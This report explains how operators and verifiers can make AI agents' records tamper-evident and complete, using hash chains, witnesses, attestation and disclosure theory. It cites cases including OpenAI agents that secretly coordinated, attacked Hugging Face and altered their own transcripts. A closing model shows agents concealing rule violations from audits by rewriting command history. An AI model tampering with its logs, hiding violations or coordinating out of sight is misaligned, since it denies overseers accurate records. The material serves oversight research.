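An inclusion proof shows that a particular entry is in the log. Suppose an auditor has the root and a copy of entry 2. The firm sends F1 and P34. The auditor hashes entry 2 to get F2, combines it with F1 to get P12, combines that with P34, and checks that the result equals the root. The proof needs two hashes for a log of four entries, and each doubling of the log adds one more. A million entries need about 20 hashes, because 2^20 is slightly more than a million. At 32 bytes per hash, the proof takes 640 bytes. For a log of 80 million events, Crosby and Wallach's prototype produced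 a proof of 3 kilobytes where a hash chain could have needed 800 megabytes.

A consistency proof shows that a newer log begins with exactly the entries of an older one. Suppose the auditor saved the root when the log had four entries, and it now has eight. The old root should match the hash of the left half of the new tree, so the firm sends only the hash of the right half. The auditor combines it with the old root and checks that the result equals the new root. If the firm had since deleted the change of account, the left half would have a different hash, and the firm could not produce a right-half hash that passes the check. Logs whose lengths are not powers of two need a few more hashes.

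Crosby and Wallach also extend the tree so that a firm can delete old entries under an agreed rule and prove that it deleted nothing else. This would let the furniture maker clear its logs regularly without raising suspicion.

A Merkle tree alone does not stop the firm from altering the records, because the firm can rebuild a tree as easily as a hash chain. The tree's proofs are useful only to someone who saved an earlier root and later asks for them.

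### A witness outside the firm

A witness is an outside party that regularly stores the log's length and latest fingerprint so it can detect changes to earlier entries. Suppose a witness stored "4 entries, 853" on the evening of 4 March, and the firm deleted the change of account the next morning. The log now has three entries and ends in 609, which doesn't match the witness's record. If the log has grown to 300 entries by the time anyone checks, the witness asks for the fingerprint after the fourth entry, which should still be 853.

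With the toy function, the firm could cheat by adding a harmless fourth entry that counts as 590. Since 7 × 609 + 590 = 4853, the fingerprint would again be 853. SHA-256 is designed to prevent this. It has 2^256 possible fingerprints, far too many for anyone to find a matching entry by trial and error.

A witness can stop the firm itself from altering the log undetected, which none of the earlier techniques could do alone. halo-record's witness receives only a count and a fingerprint, so it learns very little about the firm's business but also cannot restore what the firm deleted. It could show that the log had changed, but not that the missing entry concerned Larch Timber's account.

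The firm can still rewrite anything the witness has not yet covered. If the witness visits at midnight, the furniture maker has almost fifteen hours to remove an entry made at 09:14. Bindschaedler and colleagues shorten this period by publishing a fingerprint on a public blockchain after every 100 events, which is every 100 seconds for an agent that logs one event per second. They estimate that this would cost $2.30 per 100,000 events on a low-cost network built on Ethereum, compared with $6,885 on Ethereum itself.

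Help Net Security's *Halo-record* explains that a firm acting as its own witness proves nothing to its customers. Kuan plans to fund the project by selling a hosted witness service.

### One log for the auditor and another for the supplier

The furniture maker could keep two logs from the start instead of rewriting one. It could show its auditor the log with four entries and Larch Timber the one with three, and both would verify. Engineers call this a split view. In the tests by Bindschaedler and colleagues, neither the hash chain nor the Merkle tree exposed a second version of the log, but comparison with the published fingerprints exposed it in all ten trials.

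The auditor and Larch Timber could discover the trick by comparing fingerprints. If the firm had signed both fingerprints, the two signatures would prove that it had issued conflicting logs. But Larch Timber may not know who the auditor is or that it should ask.

Witnesses can make the comparison for them. According to transparency.dev's *Can I Get a Witness Network*, each witness stores the last fingerprint it signed for a log and signs a new one only after checking a consistency proof between the two. Larch Timber can then refuse any log that lacks enough witness signatures.

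One witness's signature is not enough, because the firm could show different versions of the records to different witnesses. A 2022 mailing-list post from Sigsum, a project that builds public logs of signed checksums, explains that a witness's signature means only that nobody has shown that witness a conflicting version.

Another Sigsum post explains how many signatures to require when some witnesses are dishonest. In the worst case, dishonest witnesses sign both versions and the firm divides the honest ones evenly between them. With five witnesses, one of them dishonest, each version could collect three signatures. Requiring four prevents the split view, and an honest firm can still get four if the dishonest witness refuses to sign. If two of the five are dishonest, no threshold protects against both a split view and refusals to sign.

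### Attestation

A witness cannot check whether an entry was true when the harness wrote it. When Dai and colleagues made aider falsify its own records, the false entries went into a valid hash chain. Attestation helps by proving which program wrote the record. It relies on a trusted execution environment, an area of a computer that the hardware isolates from the rest of the machine, including the owner's other software.

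Jin, Duan and colleagues (2026), in *Proof-of-Guardrail in AI Agents and What (Not) to Trust from It*, use one to prove that an agent's replies passed through a particular safety filter. Their method would also suit a program that writes logs:

1. The hardware loads the program into the isolated area and computes the program's hash.
2. The program does its work and hashes its input and output.
3. The hardware signs these hashes with a key that the operator cannot extract.
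4. The verifier computes the hash of the published program independently, compares it with the signed one, and checks the signature against the hardware company's certificate.

The researchers tried to defeat their system by changing the filter's code in 10 trials, the signed statement in 100 and the agent's reply in 100. The check detected every change.

The verifier has to trust whoever made the hardware. *AI Identity* (2026) lists the main products: Intel's SGX and TDX, AMD's SEV-SNP and ARM's TrustZone. Jin and colleagues used Amazon's Nitro Enclaves, so their verifier trusts Amazon. Sokolov observes in *Hardware-rooted attestation for AI-agent evidence* (2026) that attestation moves the trust elsewhere rather than removing it. This is still an improvement for Larch Timber, a furniture maker, because Intel has no stake in its invoices.

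Researchers have begun to combine attestation with agents' records. Sokolov ties the hash of an action's outcome to a hardware signature that also covers the model's identity. In a small trial, the check accepted a valid record and detected a swapped model, a reused signature and a forged outcome. The trial used a simulated security chip, a stand-in for the model and an invented record, so it shows only that the steps work together.

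Rowstron (2026), in *Agentic Witnessing*, applies the idea to an AI auditor that inspects a company's private files from inside a trusted execution environment. The auditor and the company each keep a hash chain of the conversation:

```
H(i) = H( H(i-1) || question(i) || answer(i) )
```

The auditor and the company both sign the latest fingerprint whenever they exchange a message, so neither can later change the record of what the auditor asked or what the company showed it. Rowstron tried the system on the code behind 21 published computer science papers. *Trusted AI Agents in the Cloud* (2025) goes further and describes how to attest the whole system around an agent, including the model, the agent's code and the user's input.

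Attestation stops an operator from secretly replacing the logging program with one that falsifies records, but it does not make the genuine program accurate. SWE-agent left tool calls out of its records while running exactly as published, so attestation would have confirmed those records as genuine. An attested agent can also acquire new tools without anyone noticing, according to *Governing Dynamic Capabilities* (2026).

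### What sealing costs

Several papers measure the delay that their systems add, including *Proof of Execution* (2026), which places a gateway and a recorder around an agent's tools. The measurements come from different machines and workloads, so only large differences between them mean much.

| System | What the measurement covers | Time |
|---|---|---|
| Bindschaedler and colleagues | logging one event with a hash chain, Merkle tree and prepared blockchain entry | 48 microseconds, against 20 for a plain log |
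| *Agent Trust Infrastructure (ATI)* | all security checks on a request with one tool call | 174 microseconds |
| *Proof of Execution* | gateway and recorder, per execution | 2.7 milliseconds |
| Jin and colleagues | running the agent and its filter in trusted hardware | 25% to 38% longer, plus 98 milliseconds per attestation |

A model call usually takes seconds, so the delay added by sealing is no reason to leave an agent's log unsealed. Sealing also needs little storage, with the sealed log of Bindschaedler and colleagues taking 512 bytes per event, compared with 272 for the plain one. Attestation can require a much more expensive server. Jin and colleagues paid $0.192 an hour for one with enough memory to run the isolated area, 18.5 times the price of the small server that the agent would otherwise have needed. The furniture maker could reduce this expense by attesting only the program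 that writes its log.

### Events that never reached the log

A witness can show that the firm deleted an entry after the witness stored the entry's fingerprint, but it cannot reveal an event that the harness never recorded. Contrary to Halo-record's documentation, a witness therefore cannot prove that the log is complete, so Zhao's proof that a firm's own log cannot clear the firm still holds when an outsider keeps checkpoints of that log.

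A partial record can pass every check described above. *Who Audits Whom, on What Substrate, with What Evidence?* describes a company that took fingerprints of 3,413 public web addresses. The company had to exclude 82 because its software might have read only part of the content. In 74 cases the software had stopped at exactly 8,388,608 bytes, its reading limit. The fingerprints were correct, but only for the part the software had read. The paper therefore proposes that every important record state whether the observation finished, what it was meant to cover and what it left out.

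*HANSARD* (2026) proposes recorders in trusted hardware that number every event on each channel they monitor, such as tool calls or messages between agents. If an entry later disappears, it leaves a gap in the numbering. This works only on channels that have a recorder. If no recorder monitors the supplier database, the change of account gets no number, and the furniture maker's sealed, witnessed and attested log still runs from 1 to 3 without a gap.

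## When the monitored party decides what verifiers see

Suppose the furniture maker's log for 4 March is complete, sealed and witnessed, with the change to Larch Timber's account as entry 2. Larch Timber still learns nothing from it until someone, usually the monitored party, shows it that entry. The agent may report on itself or present certificates others wrote about it, or the operator may export its logs on request.

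### Agents that report on themselves

The easiest way to find out what an agent did is to ask it. The invoice agent could send the finance staff a summary every evening, or its harness could give it a tool for reporting problems. Its report may include information that no log contains, such as why it trusted a particular email.

The weakness is that the agent chooses what to mention. Its summary for 4 March might read "Paid invoice 4471, 8,400 euros, approved by A. Moreau", without mentioning the new account. An agent controlled by a thief would omit the change on purpose, while one fooled by the forged email might omit it because the change seemed routine.

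Agents that know something is wrong do not reliably report it. In July 2026, agents that OpenAI was testing for hacking skill found a way to exchange messages, and about 700 of them attacked Hugging Face. *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) found that agents often recognised in their written reasoning that the attack lay outside their task. One agent judged it malicious and stayed out. But the investigators found no agent that tried to tell a human, and agents very rarely considered doing so. Agents might report more reliably if they had a reporting tool and clear instructions to use it.

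Like the firm's own log, a self-report is therefore worth having mainly for what it admits.

### Credentials that an agent presents

An agent can also carry other people's statements about it. The World Wide Web Consortium has standardised a format for such statements, called verifiable credentials. An *issuer* signs a statement, a *holder* keeps it and decides when to show it, and a *verifier* checks the signature. These roles are like those of a university, a graduate and an employer when the graduate shows the employer a diploma.

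Suppose an audit firm tests the invoice agent in January and signs this credential:

```
issuer:     the audit firm
subject:    invoice-agent 2.4
statement:  passed test of controls on supplier bank details
issued:     2026-01-15
expires:    2026-12-31
status:     position 5 in the audit firm's status list
```

When a new supplier wants assurance before dealing with the agent, the agent presents the credential. The supplier checks the signature with the audit firm's public key. Neither the agent nor the furniture maker can forge or edit the credential.

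In April the audit firm investigates the Larch Timber payment and signs another credential, which states that the agent changed an account without a phone call. The new signature is as valid as the January one, but the audit firm gives the credential to the holder, whose software stores it in the agent's wallet and keeps presenting the January credential. The next supplier sees that genuine, unexpired credential but not the bad report. Some credential formats also let the holder reveal only certain fields, which protects privacy but allows the same kind of omission within a single credential.

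The status line in the January credential closes part of this gap. The audit firm publishes a list with one digit for each credential it has issued, 0 if the credential still stands and 1 if the firm has withdrawn it. After the April investigation, the start of the list looks like this:

```
position:  0 1 2 3 4 5 6 7
status:    0 0 0 0 0 1 0 0
```

The supplier downloads the list from the audit firm, finds a 1 at position 5 and rejects the credential. The agent cannot remove the reference to the list, because the audit firm's signature covers it. The agent can no longer present the good result without directing the supplier to the list where the audit firm announces a bad one. In the Consortium's version, a list has at least 131,072 positions and the supplier downloads all of them, so the audit firm cannot tell from the download which agent the supplier is checking.

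A status list works only if the audit firm learns about the adverse event, and it may depend on the furniture maker's own logs for that. The supplier also has to fetch a recent copy of the list. The digit shows that the audit firm withdrew the credential, but not why. And the list covers only credentials that the agent chooses to present, so the furniture maker could obtain a new certificate from a less demanding issuer, or register the same software as a new agent with no history.

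The supplier could also insist on seeing the latest audit result before doing business. A refusal would then be a warning, although a missing result is hard to interpret when some honest agents have never been audited.

### Logs that the operator exports

Most verifiers who want more than a summary or a certificate have to ask the operator for its logs. The operator decides how long to keep them, which entries match the request and which words to black out. The furniture maker could hide the fraud, even by accident, at any of these points without altering an entry.

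Suppose a clerk searches the four log entries for 4 March. A search for "4471" finds only the reading of the invoice. A search for "8,400" finds the approval and the payment but misses the change of account. A search for "Larch Timber" finds the change but misses the payment, because that entry lists only an account number. Each export would accurately show the results of the clerk's search.

Redaction can do similar damage. If the firm blacks out all bank account numbers, which sounds like an ordinary privacy precaution, Larch Timber cannot see that account 7730 is not its own.

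A verifier can reduce these risks by writing its own search, or at least by obtaining the exact search terms and the number of entries those terms excluded. Neither step helps if the retention period has ended and the operator has deleted the log.

### Cruise's account of a crash

Self-driving car companies have faced these problems for longer than companies that operate office agents. On 2 October 2023 in San Francisco, a car with a human driver hit a pedestrian and threw her into the path of a driverless car operated by Cruise, a subsidiary of General Motors. The Cruise car hit her and stopped, then dragged her about six metres as it tried to pull over.

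The car's cameras had recorded all of this, and Cruise had the footage when it met regulators the next day. According to the suspension order that California's Department of Motor Vehicles issued later that month, the footage Cruise showed the department ended when the car first stopped. The department learned of the dragging from another government agency. Cruise maintained that it had shown the department the whole video.

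The law firm Quinn Emanuel, which Cruise hired to investigate, found that Cruise staff had planned to play the video and let regulators notice the dragging for themselves. Connection problems interfered with the video in some meetings, and the staff did not mention the dragging aloud. The firm blamed poor leadership and an adversarial attitude towards regulators, and did not find that Cruise had set out to deceive them.

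Cruise also left the dragging out of a written report to the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration, the federal car safety regulator. In September 2024, Cruise agreed to pay $1.5 million under a consent order with the agency. In November 2024, in an agreement with federal prosecutors, it admitted submitting a false report to influence a federal investigation and agreed to pay a $500,000 fine.

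Cruise never altered the footage, so a seal or witness would not have helped here. It helped that several agencies had dealt with Cruise and could compare what they knew, much as the auditor and Larch Timber could compare fingerprints to expose a split view.

### Missing crash data in *Benavides v. Tesla*

In April 2019, a Tesla Model S using the company's Autopilot driver-assistance system ran through a junction in Key Largo, Florida, killing Naibel Benavides Leon and badly injuring her boyfriend, Dillon Angulo. In the resulting lawsuit in Miami federal court, one dispute concerned a package of data the car had assembled at the moment of the crash.

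According to the plaintiffs, the car sent this package to Tesla's servers within minutes and then deleted its own copy. Tesla told them it could not find the data. Experts working for the plaintiffs recovered evidence from the car's Autopilot computer that Tesla had received the package, and Tesla then found it on its servers. Tesla's lawyers admitted that the company had handled the data clumsily but denied that it had hidden anything.

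In August 2025 the jury found Tesla one-third responsible for the crash and awarded about $243 million against it, including $200 million in punitive damages. Judge Beth Bloom refused to overturn the verdict in February 2026. Tesla had said after the trial that it would appeal. The verdict concerned the car's design and Tesla's warnings to drivers, so it did not settle whether the company had deliberately concealed the data.

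The plaintiffs could challenge Tesla's answer because a physical computer had survived outside the company's control. If the furniture maker rents its harness from a software platform, Larch Timber will have no such computer to examine.

### OpenAI, Hugging Face and the first reports

OpenAI held all of these powers in the Hugging Face incident. It developed and operated the agents, stored their transcripts and messages, and decided after the attack who could examine those records.

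| Date in 2026 | Event |
|---|---|
| Around 26 May | An OpenAI team notices an agent exchanging messages with others and reaching the internet without permission |
| 27 June | A security alert leads staff to a group of agents under test; the staff on call advise that the test need not stop |
| 5 July | OpenAI takes a compromised internal service offline and preserves its storage |
| 11 to 13 July | Agents compromise parts of Hugging Face's systems |
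| 16 July | Hugging Face announces that an autonomous AI agent has attacked it |
| 19 July | OpenAI detects suspicious activity inside the company |
| 20 July | OpenAI informs Hugging Face |
| 21 July | OpenAI informs the public |

The date of Hugging Face's announcement comes from Fortune (2026), and the other dates come from OpenAI's August technical report. In that report, OpenAI concedes that some early signals could have triggered an earlier response. In early July, its incident response leaders did not realize that the agents were communicating with one another, although other staff had seen them do so.

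By OpenAI's own account, Hugging Face announced the attack three days before OpenAI detected anything suspicious. It could do so because the agents had acted on its servers, where OpenAI had no control over what Hugging Face noticed or published. Like the furniture maker's bank, Hugging Face was an outsider whose systems the harmful action had to pass through.

Its records could show the attack but not the agents' instructions, their reasoning or how many had taken part. OpenAI held all of that information.

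Retention periods also matter. OpenAI detected the suspicious activity 54 days after the events of 26 May. By then, an operator that cleared its logs every thirty days would have lost the records of the early warnings.

### The terms of the outside investigation

OpenAI invited two outside organisations to study the agents' behaviour: METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, and Redwood Research, which works on AI safety. Wijk and Cotra came from METR, and Greenblatt came from Redwood and worked under contract to METR. They reached an agreement with OpenAI on 29 July and published their report on 26 August, the same day OpenAI published its own.

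| Subject | Terms |
|---|---|
| Time | six days on OpenAI's premises, over three visits; the original plan was two days |
| Dates in scope | 26 June to 13 July, chosen by OpenAI; nearly all the transcripts dated from 7 July or later |
| Questions in scope | seven, including which models took part, what instructions they had, how they reasoned and whether they hid their actions |
| Questions out of scope | OpenAI's safeguards, its own investigation and planned fixes, the extent of the security breach, and whether the incident was part of a wider pattern |
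| Records | about 1,300 transcripts with the agents' raw reasoning, and more than 70,000 messages and files that agents had exchanged |
| Access | interviews with OpenAI researchers and requests for data, but no direct access to OpenAI's systems or to the main model involved |
| Publication | OpenAI could redact any non-public information except a general description of the scope and terms |
| Quoted reasoning | at most thirty passages word for word |
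| Money | no fee, but free use of OpenAI's models, worth about $400,000 |

Some of these terms were fairly generous. The transcripts contained the agents' reasoning, which companies rarely show to outsiders, and OpenAI attested that it had not redacted the transcripts. Six of the seven questions closely resembled ones METR had already proposed for such investigations. OpenAI asked for the seventh, which was whether the design of the hacking test had contributed to the agents' behaviour.

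OpenAI chose 13 July as the closing date because the last meaningful attack on Hugging Face happened that day. Hugging Face also reported that it cut off the agents' access then. But the agents went on to compromise more of OpenAI's own infrastructure after that date, so the window fitted the harm to Hugging Face better than the agents' misconduct as a whole.

The main model, which accounted for about 95% of the agents in the attack, was an internal research model that OpenAI had deactivated and encrypted. The investigators could read what the model had done but could not run it again to see how it would behave under other instructions. OpenAI told them that its own researchers could not use it either.

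### How the investigators found the missing transcripts

At the start of the first visit, OpenAI provided about 80 transcripts it had selected. When the investigators asked for more, it added about 200 and then, late on the last day, the full set of messages. It had chosen the transcripts by searching for signs of the intrusion. In their first draft, Wijk and colleagues wrote that they could not draw confident conclusions, partly because they did not know how complete the data were.

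On 3 August they sent OpenAI a proposal for broader data. They also offered to proceed with what they had if they could describe its limits. OpenAI accepted that offer, explaining that the broader data would take substantially longer to assemble.

During the second visit, the investigators estimated how much was missing from the transcripts by drawing 100 messages at random and trying to trace each one to the transcript of the agent that wrote it. Fifteen of the messages concerned the attack on Hugging Face, and the investigators could find the writers of only three of those in the transcripts. OpenAI searched more thoroughly and found six. It then tried to trace about 300 messages that clearly concerned the attack and succeeded with 25% of them. Allowing for writers that the search had missed, OpenAI concluded that the transcripts covered roughly 30% of the agents' activity.

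OpenAI then invited the investigators back and provided 1,196 transcripts, some of which they already had. This time it followed a simple, transparent rule, selecting the agents that had used the main message board during the attack. In a new sample of 100 messages, the investigators found the exact action behind 93 and identified the likely writer of six more. They concluded that the agents in their data produced well over 95% of the board's activity.

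The agents had left messages as well as transcripts, so the investigators could compare the two. The same kind of check exposed omissions in the Hearsay experiments. Both sets came from OpenAI, so the comparison could reveal a poor selection of transcripts but not an event missing from both.

The investigators learned only on their third visit that agents had altered parts of about 7% of the transcripts reviewed. If OpenAI had held them to the two days first planned, their report would have been based on less than a third of the relevant activity and would probably have omitted this finding. OpenAI deserves credit for extending the access, but the original terms did not require it to.

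### What readers of the report could check

The investigators gave OpenAI a version of the report that quoted more than 100 passages of the agents' raw reasoning. OpenAI limited the public version to thirty, citing intellectual property. The investigators chose which thirty to keep, paraphrased others and marked every paraphrase with curly brackets. They also stated at the top of the report that, except where noted, OpenAI had redacted nothing else important to their conclusions.

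That statement is a sensible safeguard because it lets someone who saw the removed text vouch that it was unimportant. Readers still have to take the investigators' word for some of the numbers. For example, the agents' working environments sometimes restarted, which erased part of their transcripts. The investigators first calculated that restarts had erased 7.5% of the agents' activity after they joined the message board, but considered this too high and lowered their estimate to 3% to 4%. OpenAI redacted part of the calculation and the reasons for lowering the figure, so readers cannot repeat that step.

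The data covered a little over 90% of the activity on the message board. Another article in Fortune (2026) asked why OpenAI had failed to preserve about 10% of the agents' logs, probably referring to this gap. Restarts had erased part of the activity. But some transcripts broke off early for reasons the investigators could not determine, and a fuller copy may exist, so "failed to preserve" may be too strong for that part of the gap.

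The investigators also needed OpenAI's help to read the records. Many transcripts ran to millions of tokens, the word fragments that language models process, and three people could not read more than 1,000 transcripts in six days. They delegated most of the analysis to agents running GPT-5.6 Sol, the OpenAI model that had powered about 5% of the agents in the attack. OpenAI supplied the computing power and raised their usage limit from 40 million to 400 million tokens a minute.

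Perrigo (2026) reported in *OpenAI’s Models Went Rogue. Investigating Them Required More AI* that the investigators warned their dependence on AI agents for analysis could weaken their findings. One agent missed a large amount of data while preparing a figure, and the investigators did not notice for some time. Another described a plainly deceptive act without making clear that it was deceptive. The investigators found no case in which the model lied to them, but they were not confident that they would have caught one.

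Examining the records therefore required more than having them. A verifier with its own computing budget and a model from another company would have relied less on OpenAI.

### Messages on a German wiki

In early September 2026, outside researchers reported that OpenAI's agents had also used a German wiki to exchange messages. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI and the Wiki Incident*, notes that these agents had been doing harmless web searches, so the behaviour did not depend on a hacking test. He also points to visits to the wiki from OpenAI's internet addresses just before the activity stopped. Fortune (2026) reports that the researchers took such signs as evidence that OpenAI staff had probably discovered the messages and shut the agents down.

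The evidence that OpenAI knew is circumstantial, but it prompted a letter from Senator Blumenthal's office (2026) on 9 September. The letter cites the researchers' suggestion that OpenAI knew by June, and asks when the company became aware that its agents might have used other sites to coordinate and why it had not disclosed these incidents.

The METR and Redwood investigation could not have settled whether the Hugging Face attack belonged to a broader pattern, because the agreed questions excluded that issue, although several OpenAI researchers had told the investigators that the models had tended to set up unauthorised message boards since at least May. The wiki messages came to light because they were on somebody else's website, where outsiders could find them without asking OpenAI.

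Mowshowitz concludes that AI companies should not be free to decide whether to disclose such events. Whatever the law already requires, the wiki shows a weakness in voluntary disclosure. An operator that chooses the scope of an investigation may know about relevant events that the investigators do not know to ask about.

### Criticism and defence of the arrangement

According to Fortune, Peter Wildeford, head of policy at the AI Policy Network, argued that the public would be furious if an aircraft manufacturer limited the scope of a crash investigation in this way. Fortune itself concluded that a regulator should have the power to investigate such incidents and compel AI companies to cooperate.

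The comparison is fair on scope. OpenAI chose the dates, agreed to the questions and could remove text from Wijk and colleagues' report. It also gave feedback on several drafts, and they changed the structure, emphasis and tone in response. They did not see OpenAI's own report before publication, and checking its claims was outside their remit.

The investigators nevertheless defend the arrangement, calling it "an excellent precedent". They argue that it is valuable to bring in independent researchers while a company is still working out what happened. OpenAI's staff answered their questions during a busy period, and the company supplied more data when the investigators pointed out gaps. No regulator could compel any of this, so the realistic alternative in August 2026 may have been OpenAI's report alone.

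METR's work depends on good relationships with AI companies, and the investigators write that they knew they might discourage companies from inviting outsiders after future incidents. This concern affected their judgment calls during drafting, editing and redaction, but they stand by their substantive conclusions.

There is little reason to doubt that they do. The report contains plenty that is unwelcome to OpenAI, and it describes its own limits in unusual detail. But the concern they describe would affect any investigator who needs the company's permission to return. An investigator who is too harsh may lose access to the next set of records, and that possibility can influence investigators even if the company never threatens anyone. Paying them from another source would not remove the problem while the company controlled access.

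The report also gave OpenAI something to cite instead of releasing the records. US Representative Greg Casar had asked the company to release logs from the incident. In its reply, OpenAI pointed to its conference presentation, its blog post and the work of METR and Redwood. Casar's office complained in a follow-up letter that the company had still not released the logs.

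## What a verifier can conclude from missing records

When OpenAI did not release the logs that Casar's office had requested, the office knew they existed because outside investigators had already examined many of them. Larch Timber would know less. If it asks the furniture maker for any record of a change to its bank details and gets nothing, the furniture maker may be hiding entry 2, or its harness may never have logged such changes. In economic theory, what a reader should conclude from silence depends largely on whether the reader knows there is something to disclose.

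### Why silence can force disclosure

Grossman (1981), in *The Informational Role of Warranties and Private Disclosure about Product Quality*, imagines a seller of boxes of apples. Buyers know that a box holds between zero and 100 apples and that the seller has counted them. The seller may be vague or silent but may not lie. A seller who announces "at least six" must have exactly six, because a seller with seven would have said "at least seven" and charged more. A seller who says nothing must have an empty box. Buyers therefore assume the lowest number that fits the seller's statement, so the seller does best to state the exact number.

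Suppose every operator of an AI agent holds a record of the agent's conduct, and a verifier who read it would give the agent a score between 0 (terrible) and 1 (faultless), with every score equally likely. The operator wants a high score and can release or withhold the record but cannot alter it. If only operators with scores above 0.9 released their records, the verifier would give each of the others their average score, 0.45. Operators with scores between 0.45 and 0.9 would then gain by releasing theirs. Once they did, the average for those still withholding would fall to 0.225, and more operators would gain by releasing. This process, which economists call unravelling, continues until only an operator with a score of 0 has nothing to gain by releasing its record.

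In *Good News and Bad News*, Milgrom (1981) reaches the same conclusion for a salesman with several pieces of data, and calls the buyer's attitude "extreme skepticism". He states that this conclusion assumes the buyer can verify the statement "I have reported everything I know." A firm cannot prove such a claim of completeness with its own log.

Milgrom then considers a buyer who can take in only some of the data. The salesman reports the most favourable pieces, and the buyer assumes that the others are no better than the worst piece reported. A verifier is likely to be in the buyer's position, since a busy agent produces far more text than a person can read. If the operator picks the sample, even a skeptical verifier learns little about the other records, so the verifier should pick the sample or draw it at random.

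### When the operator may have nothing to disclose

Dye (1985), in *Disclosure of Nonproprietary Information*, tries to explain why managers withhold information, such as earnings forecasts, whose release would not harm the firm's future earnings. He argues that investors may not know whether a manager has any information, in which case they cannot tell a manager who is withholding bad news from one who has no news.

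Smith, in *Disclosure and Financial Markets Lecture 8*, sets out the general equation, and it is easy to solve for the operators above. Let q be the probability that an operator holds a record. An operator without one cannot prove that it has none, and the verifier's best guess of its agent's score is the average, 1/2. Suppose that operators with a record withhold it if the score is below some threshold t. There are then two kinds of silent operator:

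- operators with no record, who make up a share 1 - q of all operators and have an average score of 1/2
- operators hiding a record, who make up a share q·t and have an average score of t/2

The verifier gives every silent operator the average score S of the whole group:

```
S = ( (1-q)·1/2 + q·t·t/2 ) / ( (1-q) + q·t )
```

An operator whose record scores exactly t must do equally well by releasing it or hiding it. If silence earned more than t, this operator would hide the record, and if silence earned less, operators slightly below t would release theirs. So S = t, which gives:

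```
(1-q)·t + q·t²  =  (1-q)/2 + q·t²/2
q·t² + 2(1-q)·t - (1-q)  =  0
t  =  ( sqrt(1-q) - (1-q) ) / q
```

The last line is the positive solution of the quadratic equation. Some values show how the threshold moves:

| Probability q that a record exists | Operators withhold scores below | Share of all operators who are silent | Share of silent operators who are hiding a record |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.41 | 71% | 29% |
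| 0.9 | 0.24 | 32% | 68% |
| 0.99 | 0.09 | 10% | 90% |

With 1,000 operators and q = 0.9, 100 have no record and 216 of the other 900 hide theirs. The verifier cannot tell the two groups apart, so it gives all 316 a score of 0.24. That score is too high for the operators hiding records and too low for most of the 100 without records.

The threshold falls to zero as q approaches 1, but slowly. Even when only one operator in a hundred truly lacks a record, doubt about whether a record exists lets the worst 9% of those with records hide them.

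Operators can also withhold records for the ordinary reason that disclosure has a downside. Smith's lecture covers this case too. If releasing a record lowers the operator's payoff by 0.1 on the same scale, operators withhold every score below 0.2, even though the verifier knows that all of them have records. (The threshold solves t - 0.1 = t/2.) OpenAI's logs may well contain company secrets, so its refusal is not proof of the worst. However, *Random Disclosure Costs* (2026) shows that unravelling to full disclosure remains possible as long as the loss from releasing a record never exceeds the record's value to its holder.

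Smith notes that managers disclose bad news more often than these models predict, perhaps because they fear lawsuits or want a reputation for candour. The models also assume that readers are suspicious enough to treat missing records as a bad sign. For example, a supplier who has never heard of agent logs will not think less of a firm that doesn't show one.

### How to make silence informative

*Disclosure Games with Large Evidence Spaces* (2019) reviews earlier models and finds a common theme that unravelling fails when readers don't know how much evidence exists and the holder cannot prove that it has none. The remedy is to prove that a record should exist, which pushes q towards 1.

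Numbering the entries makes missing records detectable with little overhead. If the furniture maker exports entries 1, 3 and 4, Larch Timber knows that there was an entry 2. If the furniture maker drops the last entry, Larch Timber can detect the gap by comparing the export with the entry count that a witness stored.

Scheduled reports do the same for events. Suppose the firm must send its auditor a list of changed bank accounts every month, even when the list is empty. A missing March report then can't mean that nothing changed in March. The firm could still hide a change by sending an empty list, but it would be lying rather than staying silent. Grossman's argument relies on this difference because it assumes that a law against lying works. Prosecutors could act against Cruise partly because the company had filed a written report that left out the dragging.

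A gap in the entry numbers proves only that an entry exists. If the firm withholds 9,000 of 10,000 entries as private, Larch Timber can learn almost nothing from one more missing entry. The firm could number each type of event separately, so that Larch Timber can distinguish a missing entry for a change of account from thousands of missing entries for routine emails.

Verifiable dates also help a verifier interpret missing records. *Dynamic Disclosure with(out) Timestamps* (Kolb and Zhou, 2026) models a sender who at some point receives one piece of evidence, good or bad, about a condition that changes over time. If the evidence carries a verifiable date, the sender releases good evidence immediately and bad evidence after a delay. Without a date, the sender may hold back good evidence to present it later as fresh, and may withhold bad evidence for much longer or never release it.

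Suppose the invoice agent failed a test of its payment controls in January and the furniture maker has since fixed the fault. A dated report lets the firm show that the failure is old. If the report is undated, readers might think the fault remains, so the firm has more reason to withhold it. But in this model, the sender delays even dated bad news until it no longer lowers the reader's opinion. Larch Timber's money could be gone by then, so dated reports still need a disclosure deadline.

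A deadline does not guarantee disclosure either. *Voluntary Disclosure and the Duty to Disclose* (Dye, 2013) assumes that firms with a legal duty to disclose still weigh the costs of complying against the penalty if someone catches them. It then matters how often anyone checks and what a check can find.

### Random audits of an agent that can hide its conduct

*When Does Randomized Oversight Align AI Agents That Can Conceal?* (Gans and Holden, 2026) studies this problem for an agent that can tamper with the evidence. The agent chooses whether to break a rule and, if it does, how much effort to put into hiding it. For example, it might rewrite its command history or route a step through a part of the system that keeps fewer logs. The developer chooses how often to audit, how to score the agent and how large the penalty is.

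Penalties work differently for agents than for people. A fine cannot take more than a person has, which limits how far a threat of punishment can replace inspection. An agent's developer writes the objective that the agent pursues, so it can make the penalty in that objective as large as it likes. Gans and Holden find that rare random audits can then deter every type of agent in the model, on three conditions:

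- the evidence of a violation survives concealment
- the agent cannot find out before it acts whether an audit is coming
- the penalty can exceed the loss of the reward for the task

For each way of hiding a violation, the agent compares its gain, minus the cost of hiding, with the expected penalty. It obeys if the following holds for every level of concealment:

```
gain - cost of hiding  ≤  chance of audit × chance that the audit finds it × penalty
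```

Suppose, for illustration, that breaking the rule gains the agent 10 points and the penalty is 100 points. An audit always finds a violation the agent doesn't hide. The agent can give up 4 points to hide the violation, and an audit then finds it only one time in five.

| Chance of audit | Expected cost of an open violation | Expected cost of a hidden violation | What the agent does | Chance of catching a violation |
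|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4% | 4 | 4.8 | breaks the rule openly | 4% |
| 8% | 8 | 5.6 | breaks the rule and hides it | 1.6% |
| 20% | 20 | 8 | breaks the rule and hides it | 4% |
| 35% | 35 | 11 | obeys | none to catch |

Doubling the audit rate from 4% to 8% lowers the chance of catching the agent, because hiding becomes worthwhile. A developer who saw fewer detected violations might wrongly conclude that the agent had improved. Gans and Holden prove more generally that extra auditing deters some agents, but those that still break the rule conceal at least as much as before, and the share that the auditor catches can fall. The harm these agents do to outsiders can also rise.

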